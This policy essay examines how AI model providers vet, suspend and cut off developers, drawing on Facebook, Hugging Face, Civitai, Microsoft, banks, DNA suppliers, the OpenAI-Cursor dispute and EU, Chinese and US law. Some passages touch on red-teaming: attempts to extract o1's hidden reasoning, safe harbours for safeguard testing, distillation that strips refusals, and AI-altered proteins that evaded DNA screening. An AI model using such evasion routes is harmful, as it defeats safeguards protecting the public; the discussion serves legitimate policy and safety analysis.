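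Facebook must now base penalties for developers only on the violation, the developer's conduct and history, and the law. This responds to an allegation in the Department of Justice's complaint that in 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising with it, while only asking bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data. A model provider might also be tempted to be lenient if its largest customer broke the rules.

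Even a well-meant cut-off can fail because of an ordinary mistake. In 2018, Facebook promised to stop giving an app new private data about people who had not used it for 90 days. In June 2020, one of its engineers discovered a coding error that had let some of this data through. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* argues that the whole settlement required no meaningful change to the practices that violated privacy. That seems too harsh on the developer rules, which were much more than a formality, though there is no public measure of how much misuse they have prevented.

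OpenAI could easily adopt a yearly certification that asks every developer what its product does and whether children use it, and suspend accounts that don't reply. Facebook's audit suggests that this would remove many idle accounts but catch few developers who lie.

### When the host moderates the model itself

A *model marketplace* is a website where people upload AI models for others to download or try. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, examined how three such sites decide what to remove: Hugging Face, the general software site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. The host must judge a model that could have many uses, often without knowing what people will build with it.

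In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had made it by training an open-weight model on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for extremism, then let it post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model available with more warnings and without the tools that let beginners run it. Staff later blocked it completely, and one explained that they could not find a licence or access check that would restrict the model to research.

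GitHub has struggled both to keep harmful code off its site and to avoid removing useful code. In 2019, it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, but several copycat versions were on the site in autumn 2023. In 2021, it took down demonstration code for flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available, and many objected. GitHub eventually adopted a narrower rule aimed at people using its servers to deliver malware during attacks.

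Gorwa and Veale think that login screens and similar obstacles deter casual users but do little more as long as people can download the model. Hugging Face, for example, lets uploaders require contact details, but marketplaces do not verify them. Meta initially restricted its LLaMA language model to researchers, but somebody soon put it on a file-sharing network.

Civitai is the best example of a host changing course, and of what happened next. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them (15.27%) were models tailored to imitate real people. Some of those people were minor internet personalities who might not be able to afford to get fake pornography of themselves taken down.

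In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai could only remove the models from its own site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users downloaded the models before the deadline and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban probably still did some good, because Civitai's site was easier for beginners to use than Hugging Face.

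Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets people run models in a web browser without downloading anything. Hugging Face can switch off a Space or require a filter, so it had less of an excuse for what the campaign group AI Forensics found in July 2026. The group tested nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven removed her clothes on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* adds that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output, although Hugging Face's rules prohibit such images.

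France's high commissioner for children soon referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In Washington, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent a letter asking what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

### Microsoft's approval of facial-recognition customers

The closest precedent for approving an AI model's customers and their uses is Microsoft's facial-recognition service. In June 2022, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, announced that new customers would have to apply before using the service to identify people, and that existing customers had a year to get approval. Microsoft considered both the customer and the proposed use, such as checking that a person matches the photo on an ID card. Customers did not need approval if they only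 wanted to detect whether a picture contained a face.

Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face, apart from some accessibility uses. It doubted that software could reliably infer emotions from facial expressions. The company removed these features for nearly all customers instead of screening for trustworthy ones.

Approving uses is easier for facial recognition than for a language model. A face-matching service does one thing, so a reviewer who knows where the customer will install it and whose faces it will compare knows most of what matters. A reviewer who reads that a talking toy bear will be "a friendly companion for children" knows much less about what it will say after an hour of conversation.

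Microsoft does not appear to have published how many applicants it refused, how many approved customers it later cut off, or whether fewer people were wrongly identified. Buyers could also easily switch to other suppliers. Microsoft had already said in 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments without a national law, but police could buy it from Clearview AI and other companies.

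### How well do banks know their customers?

The law requires banks to verify their customers' identities and to monitor and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. These know-your-customer checks are far more extensive than anything a model provider does, and governments can punish banks that neglect them.

The measured results are poor. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further and confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds in the EU. Ronald Pol estimated in a 2020 paper that complying with money-laundering rules cost more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered.

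Those figures leave out deterrence. A drug dealer who keeps cash in a garage because no bank will take it is worse off, even if the police never find it. Still, a system with this much money and legal force behind it should have better evidence that it works.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a more informative test for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Under international standards, these firms were supposed to identify their customers, as banks are. The same method would work well for testing model providers and resellers.

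A bank's monitoring can fail even under government supervision. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume without automated monitoring for more than six years. In 2024, it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. But the authorities could at least demand its records and penalize it for the failure.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Some of the largest suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on common screening standards. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists customer checks and DNA screening among the seven most promising of 25 measures against the misuse of biological AI.

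Someone with a dangerous design on a computer still has to turn it into physical material, and a supplier that screens orders can stop the order at that point, even if the design came from an open-weight model.

In one sobering outside test, reported in 2024, MIT researchers sent disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The test directly measured how often suppliers missed such orders. It does not show that 36 suppliers would have helped a terrorist make a working virus, which would take much more than the fragments.

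Moulange and colleagues had warned that AI design tools might help people evade screening. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft confirmed that AI-altered versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software that suppliers used. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, so they could address the weakness without waiting for an attack to reveal it. The improved tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

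### Do the same conditions hold for language models?

Refusing a customer has more effect when the customer has few other suppliers. The DNA consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, though a determined customer could look for a supplier outside it. Customers refused access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities also have few alternatives, whereas a toy maker can easily find another model. Moulange and colleagues point out that biological design tools are harder to control than large language models because many small laboratories make them and often publish them openly.

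Suppliers can also make a refusal more effective by telling each other about it. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that payment companies have dropped for reasons such as fraud, and other payment companies must check it before accepting a new merchant. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with some other AI companies, but model providers do not appear to have a common list of banned developers. Such a list would make it harder for a malicious toy maker to move from OpenAI to Google, but a mistaken ban would also hurt an honest company much more.

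Outsiders found many of the failures in these schemes. A newspaper exposed Cambridge Analytica, campaigners tested Hugging Face, and academics sent the disguised DNA orders. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing therefore looks unwise. OpenAI could let approved outside groups run test accounts without warning its enforcement staff, then publish how many of those accounts the staff caught.

A legal duty gives companies a reason to look for problems that are expensive to fix, but it has less effect on companies that ignore the law. The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found most of the biggest such sites still accessible in at least two EU countries that day, though one day is far too short to judge the ban. A duty to check developers would probably work better on OpenAI or Anthropic,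 which have known offices and a lot of revenue to lose, than on an anonymous reseller.

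## Who checks a provider that shuts a developer out?

A model provider can use the same power to cut off a careless toy maker or a competitor. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor, a code editor that had bought access to its models for nearly four years, because Elon Musk's company SpaceX had acquired Cursor. OpenAI reversed the decision in December. No court or regulator appears to have been involved in either decision.

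### Why OpenAI gave Cursor notice

Cursor helps programmers write software, using models from several companies. In February, SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, which makes Grok, a direct competitor to OpenAI's GPT. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, so a competitor of OpenAI now owned one of its larger customers.

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also wanted to be sure that customers would follow the rules when using its forthcoming Astra model, which has advanced hacking abilities.

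OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything. But its contract let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved. It gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less," according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, said the companies were talking. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that he also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor also offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with xAI.

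Programmers would have lost less than the headlines suggested. The existing OpenAI models stayed in Cursor during the notice period, though OpenAI withheld Astra. After the cutoff, programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices. This option partly conflicts with OpenAI's stated worry, because the model's answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned. However, OpenAI would have had a contract with each programmer and could have cut them off individually.

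On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline instead of ending access. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that put the GPT-6 models, including Astra, in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies and said the deal strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The announcement did not describe those protections, so outsiders cannot tell whether they solved a real problem or let both companies settle without embarrassment.

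### Anthropic's two refusals in 2025

Anthropic had done something similar to Windsurf, another code editor, in June 2025. It cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, after news reports said OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said computing power was scarce and Anthropic preferred to save it for long-term customers.

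OpenAI's purchase fell through. After a different company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, Anthropic restored access. Windsurf had not needed to repair anything.

At the end of that month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of a rule against building competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The following month, the two companies published results from safety tests on each other's models.

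### Signs of a commercial motive

A single refusal can serve several purposes. If SpaceX trained Grok on GPT's answers, that would break OpenAI's contract, help a competitor, and perhaps spread GPT's abilities without OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could sincerely object on all three grounds.

Outsiders can still check what the developer has to do to regain access. FoloToy had to fix a faulty toy bear, but Windsurf needed a different owner, so Anthropic's reasons for refusing Windsurf were mainly commercial, as Kaplan more or less said.

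The scope of a refusal and the length of notice can also help show whether a provider is worried about harm. A provider worried about one dangerous ability can withhold that ability and leave the rest available. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluations shows that it could restrict a competitor without blocking useful research, though it also suggests that Anthropic was not worried about OpenAI's staff seeing Claude's answers. A provider that gives 76 days' notice probably doesn't expect people to get hurt in the meantime, and nobody had alleged that Cursor had harmed any of its users.

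The best sign of whether a provider singles out competitors would be how it treats other customers who do the same thing. Suppose OpenAI caught 1,000 companies breaking one rule, 50 of them competitors, and cut off 40 of the competitors (80%) but only 190 of the others (20%). The competitors' violations might have been worse, but OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Providers don't publish the figures needed for this comparison.

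### The ban on training rival models

OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. xAI's terms contain a similar rule, which OpenAI pointed out, with some justification, in its statement on Cursor.

The safety argument depends on what distillation copies. Distillation trains a new model on answers the developer collected from the provider's model. If the developer asks only about programming, or deletes every refusal, the new model gets few examples of refusing dangerous requests. The provider's filters and account checks don't carry over.

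In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Generating the examples cost less than $500 in API charges. The researchers barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because of OpenAI's terms and partly because they had not built adequate safeguards.

But OpenAI's rule depends on whether the new model competes, not on whether it is safe. Suppose a toy maker trained a small model on 50,000 child-friendly GPT answers and ran it on a chip inside a toy bear. The children's conversations would never leave the house, and a narrow model might be less likely to discuss sexual kinks than a general one. OpenAI would lose a customer and could reasonably argue that the model competes with its own. A company that copied GPT's knowledge of computer attacks for internal use might be much more dangerous without selling anything that competes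 with OpenAI.

The ban also burdens honest companies most. A start-up that takes legal advice will obey it, while the Chinese laboratories that collected Claude's answers used thousands of fraudulent accounts. If every leading provider has such a rule, a newcomer cannot legally train on any of their models' answers, even though those providers trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing. Providers can fairly argue on commercial grounds that nobody will spend billions on a model that others can copy for a few hundred dollars. They should make that argument openly instead of relying on safety to justify the whole rule.

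A narrower rule could ban the copying of dangerous abilities and allow small, specialised models that pass a published safety test. This would be somewhat less safe, because tests miss things and a developer could train the model further after it passes.

### When Meta shut chatbots out of WhatsApp

Competition law limits refusals like these, and the European Commission recently enforced it against Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta acted as the owner of a messaging platform rather than as a model provider, but it too controlled an API that other companies needed.

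Businesses can use WhatsApp's API to talk to their customers. Until January 2026, WhatsApp's users could also reach ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through it (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta had changed its terms in October 2025 to exclude providers whose primary service was AI (Digital Watch, *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*). An airline could still use a chatbot to rebook passengers, but the only general-purpose assistant left was Meta's own.

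Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp in December 2025, and the European Commission opened its own investigation that month. Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered in March 2026 to readmit its competitors for a fee, and in May to readmit them free for one month. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, and the Commission treated the fee as equivalent to the ban.

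On 9 June, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Meta faces fines of up to 10% of annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free. (OpenAI, which benefited from this order, gave notice to Cursor less than three months later.)

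The Commission published its full reasoning in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and the investigation has no deadline.

A developer that loses access to a model is unlikely to get the same help. The Commission acted because Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Cursor could offer Claude and Grok the day after OpenAI left, so it would be hard to argue that it needed GPT. Europe's rules on switching between cloud services wouldn't have helped either because, as Constantin notes, they protect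 only customers who choose to leave a provider.

Such orders are also rare and fairly slow. This was only the second of its kind under the EU's 2003 competition regulation, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. It came about five months after the chatbots had to leave WhatsApp, which is long enough for a small company to go out of business.

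The order restored the old terms, so Meta can presumably still protect its users by removing an assistant that breaks them.

### Small developers and whole countries

Cursor had a negotiated contract, a notice period and an owner with bargaining power, while a toy maker that signed up with an email address and a credit card has only the standard terms and an appeal form. If OpenAI wrongly judges the company's talking bear to be harmful and cuts off access, the company may never learn which conversation caused the trouble, and its customers' bears will not talk while it appeals.

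An appeal is little use to a developer in an excluded country, because the provider hasn't accused them of anything. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad in September 2025, arguing that Chinese law can force them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

That is a serious reason to keep a powerful model from a Chinese defence contractor, but a weaker reason to refuse a linguist in Shanghai, who may then turn to a shadow API and unknowingly publish results from the wrong model. Providers could let verified universities apply for access to ordinary models, though Anthropic found that fraudsters had exploited its educational accounts. Providers would therefore have to check individual researchers, and some impostors would get through.

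### Researchers who break the rules to test them

Safety researchers often have to do what a provider forbids to test whether its safeguards work. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warning emails to people who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warnings got in the way of safety testing.

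*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A *legal safe harbour* would be a promise not to sue them, and a *technical safe harbour* would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep impostors out, universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or somebody outside the company could review suspensions afterwards.

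Providers have since made limited progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid selected researchers to break particular safeguards, including those against biological weapons. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. But in the paid programmes, the company chooses what to test and often who may test it. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing still applies to everyone else.

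A protected account should not be very dangerous, since the model's own refusals still apply. An impostor would mainly gain more attempts to get past them. Providers could reduce this risk by capping attempts and excluding from these accounts the models they reserve for vetted customers.

### What fairer procedures would cost

Providers have good reasons to want discretion over suspensions. Requiring a hearing before every suspension would leave dangerous products running in the meantime. A detailed explanation could teach a malicious developer what to hide next time, or expose the person who reported the abuse. Appeals also take staff time. A half-hour review for each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found would have occupied one person for nearly seven years.

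These problems call for different procedures in different cases. For illustration, suppose a provider suspends 1,000 developers a year, 50 of them by mistake. If it suspends first and settles every appeal in five days, the 50 honest developers lose a total of 250 days of service. If it instead gives everyone 14 days' notice, the honest developers can clear up the mistake and lose nothing, but the other 950 get a total of 13,300 more days in which to break the rules. Notice is better only if a day of honest service is worth more than about 53 times the harm from a day of violations.

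That could be true if the violation is a missing label saying that a voice is artificial. It's surely false for malware.

| Procedure | What it would improve | What it would cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Name the broken rule and give an example | Honest developers could fix their products | Little, if the provider keeps its detection methods secret |
| Give notice before minor penalties | Customers would not lose a product overnight | Violations continue until the deadline |
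| Let a second person decide appeals from verified developers | Mistakes would last days, not months | Some malicious developers would talk their way back in |
| Protect registered researchers' accounts | Outsiders could test safeguards | Impostors would get more attempts |
| Publish refusals by reason, and by whether the customer is a competitor | Outsiders could look for bias | Almost nothing |
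| Send disputes with competitors to an independent arbitrator | The provider would not judge its own rival | Delay, and a risk that sensitive evidence leaks |

An arbitrator would be too expensive for most bans but not for a dispute like Cursor's. The provider could still suspend a customer immediately if it had evidence of danger, and the arbitrator could then decide whether the suspension should last. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which would have given an arbitrator time to hear both sides on whether SpaceX was likely to break the terms, while OpenAI continued to withhold Astra.

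## What does the law ask of model providers about their customers?

No law required OpenAI to review apps before launch or prevented it from dropping the review in 2022. Four years later, neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule requiring model providers to approve a customer's product, such as a toy maker's bear, or to ask who will use it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, but the order lasted 18 days. China requires providers to act against users they catch breaking the law. Most of what providers require of developers comes from contracts the providers wrote themselves.

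### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides duties between the company that provides a general-purpose model and the company that builds a product on it. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how these duties pass along the supply chain through mandatory information sharing. Most of this information goes downstream, from the model provider to the company building the product.

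Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give developers enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of product it can go into, and the acceptable use policy. An EU toy maker that uses OpenAI's model should therefore receive OpenAI's ban on sexual role-play with children. But Article 53 doesn't require OpenAI to find out whether its customer makes toys. Companies that release open-weight models under a free licence don't have to give developers this documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

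Developers can report a provider that breaks these rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A toy maker could use the channel to complain about missing documentation, but not to challenge a suspension like FoloToy's, because the rules give developers no right to access a model.

The Act is stricter about *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. *Article 25* of the Act makes a company responsible for a high-risk system if it turns a general-purpose system into one, for example by building a hiring tool. The model's supplier must agree in writing to give that company the information and technical access it needs to comply.

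Article 25 also exempts the original provider of a general-purpose system from having to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one, if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may do so. The exemption doesn't require the provider to enforce this ban, so a sentence in a usage policy could relieve the provider of the duty without stopping anyone from building a bad hiring tool.

None of Article 25 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. A high-risk toy on sale before that date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether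 replacing the language model would count as such a change.

It is also doubtful that a talking bear counts as high-risk. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for convenience or user assistance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A toy maker would say that its chatbot only entertains, while a parent whose child had followed the bear's instructions for lighting a match would say that it endangers safety. Even if the parent is right, the classification covers only products that require an outside body's assessment, and toy makers can often assess their own toys if they follow published standards.

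### Vetting as one option on a list

The EU comes closer to recommending gating in its code of practice, which model providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for such models. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

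Signatories must take safety measures appropriate to the risk. The chapter gives eight examples, one of which includes "limiting API access to vetted users". Others include filters and training the model to refuse. If a risk remains unacceptable, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers fit the vetted-access example, but a company could choose another method if it worked well enough. The chapter deals with dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so it does little about lesser harms such as a teddy bear that makes rude remarks.

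The chapter also gives outside testers some protection. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This is more permissive than OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing, but signatories still choose the evaluators.

The EU's ban on "nudify" tools, now in force, requires more of companies whose products other people might misuse. It prohibits selling an AI system that is designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's explanatory text lists usage restrictions, abuse detection and filters among the possible safeguards.

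Masaki Matsushita's app, which used xAI's Grok to undress a woman in a test picture, would probably have broken this ban before he tightened the app's settings. It is less clear whether xAI would have broken it too, because the ban applies to AI *systems* and it is debatable whether a model behind an API is one.

### China's duty to act against users

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, go further. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service to respond, for instance by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. The provider must also keep records and report to the authorities. The measures cover services offered through an API, so the duty should also apply when the user is a toy maker building on a Chinese company's model.

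Article 14 applies only after a provider discovers a problem, and it doesn't require advance approval of each product. But the measures also make providers responsible for the content their services produce, which gives them a strong reason to look for problems.

China's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, reproduced in AGORA, would have required users to supply their real identities. The final measures dropped this requirement, but the country's Cybersecurity Law separately requires identity checks for many internet services.

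Chinese law counts some political criticism as illegal content, so Article 14 may require a provider to cut off government critics as well as fraudsters. No published figures show how often providers cut off either group.

### American customer checks that stopped at a proposal

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), report certain transactions in which foreigners might train AI models. The government was worried about large models that could help with cyberattacks.

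The public comment period closed in April 2024, and the Commerce Department bureau does not appear to have adopted the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists it as "processing consultation".

Even if adopted, the rule would not have affected Kumma, because it covered rented computers rather than access to a finished model. It might have helped with foreign criminals who run large open-weight models, whom model providers can't stop. Such a criminal may need to rent a server, and the cloud company could then check his identity.

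A newer rule does restrict some cloud customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that Commerce published it on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres will need to know who owns their customers, but they won't need to know what content those customers' products give children.

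### Companion-chatbot laws and the senators' letter

Several American rules protect people who talk to a chatbot, but they place the duty on whoever offers it to the public. New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

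A toy bear that remembers a child and acts as a friend could well be a companion chatbot under California's definition, which would make the toy maker the operator. OpenAI would probably not become an operator just by supplying the model, so neither state's law gives it a duty to vet toy makers.

In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing AI toys deceptively. Their letter, reproduced in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026), cites test conversations with a plush bear and a plush bunny. The senators found it troubling that OpenAI had agreed to work with Mattel despite OpenAI's own age limit for ChatGPT. But they asked the FTC to act against the companies selling the toys, not the companies supplying the models.

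Their letter is a request and creates no new duty. It does cite an existing law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. A toy maker that records children without that consent can break the law even if the toy never says anything inappropriate.

### Would liability make providers look harder?

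Instead of requiring checks, a law could make model providers pay when a customer's product hurts someone. Existing EU law protects web hosts against liability for their customers' illegal activity. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) argues that AI providers lack this protection because they help perform the application's functions. It also argues that they often share responsibility with their customers for handling personal data.

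Even if a model provider lacks legal protection, an injured person still needs a legal claim against it, possibly under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable if the component makes the whole product defective, but it has a defence if the fault lies in the product's overall design. OpenAI would no doubt argue that GPT-4o was a reasonable model for adults and that the fault lay in FoloToy's decision to put it in a toy bear.

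American courts often apply a similar rule, under which a component's supplier can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such a claim against Google over the death of her son, who had used Character.AI. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish whether Google was liable.

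This rule could discourage careful vetting, because a provider that reviews a toy bear's design and demands changes plays a larger part in the product than one that only takes a credit card number.

The best argument for provider liability is that the toy maker may be small, overseas and unable to pay. A parent in Ohio would find it much easier to collect damages from OpenAI than from a company in Shenzhen. Liability would also give OpenAI a financial reason to ask developers about toys at sign-up.

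A provider might also refuse all toy makers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each toy maker brings the provider $2,000 in profit a year and has a 1 in 500 chance of costing it a $5 million judgment. The expected cost is $10,000, so the provider won't serve toy makers without checking them. If a $500 review prevents 90% of the cases, the expected cost including the review falls to $1,500, and the provider will review toy makers and accept most of them. If the review prevents only half, the cost is $5,500, and the provider will turn every toy maker away, including the 499 in 500 who would have caused no such harm. Some of them would use an open-weight model instead, and the parent in Ohio could then sue only the toy maker.

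Whether providers monitor their customers for misuse depends on what triggers liability. If a provider pays only for harm it knew about, its lawyers may advise it to monitor less. If it pays regardless of what it knew, it can save money by monitoring more, but also by refusing whole categories of customer.

A sensible compromise would protect providers that ask whether a product is for children, test each children's product for an hour, and act on credible reports within a few days. Companies might treat these steps as a formality, so a regulator would have to run surprise tests. The rule should also state that reviewing a product does not by itself make the provider responsible for its design.

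### Regulating the bear itself

The law can also hold the toy maker responsible instead of the model provider, as the EU's new toy regulation does. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* page says manufacturers should, where appropriate, ensure that digital toys pose no risk to children's mental health. Each toy will need a digital product passport showing that it complies, which should help customs officers and market inspectors. But Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that most of the regulation will not apply until 1 August 2030, more than four years after Kumma was suspended. Until then, toys must comply with the older directive.

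A duty on the toy maker still applies if the maker switches to another company's model, whereas OpenAI's control over the bear ends. An inspector can also talk to the finished toy for an hour, as PIRG did. The duty also covers harms unrelated to the model, such as a camera that takes pictures without permission. In September 2025, the FTC took action against the robot-toy maker Apitor because its app let a Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent.

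Product rules work less well when there is no identifiable company or finished product to inspect:

| Harm | Duty on the product's maker | Duty on the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| A careless company's bear gives a child dangerous advice | Reaches it, whichever model the bear uses | Reaches it until the company switches models |
| A toy secretly records or photographs a child | Reaches it | Mostly misses it |
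| An anonymous developer sells a nudify app | Often fails, because nobody can find the developer | Helps if the app uses a provider's model |
| A user writes scams with an honest company's chatbot | Helps only if the company must prevent misuse | Helps if the provider can identify the user |
| A customer wants help with a cyberattack | Misses it, because there may be no product | Helps most while few other models are good enough |

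For toys, the maker should therefore have the main duty, and importers and shops should be responsible for what they sell. Model providers could still help inspectors. If toy makers had to tell inspectors which model a toy used and through which account, an inspector could warn the provider on the day the toy failed its test. The provider would not have to search for the account, as OpenAI did with the Alilo bunny.
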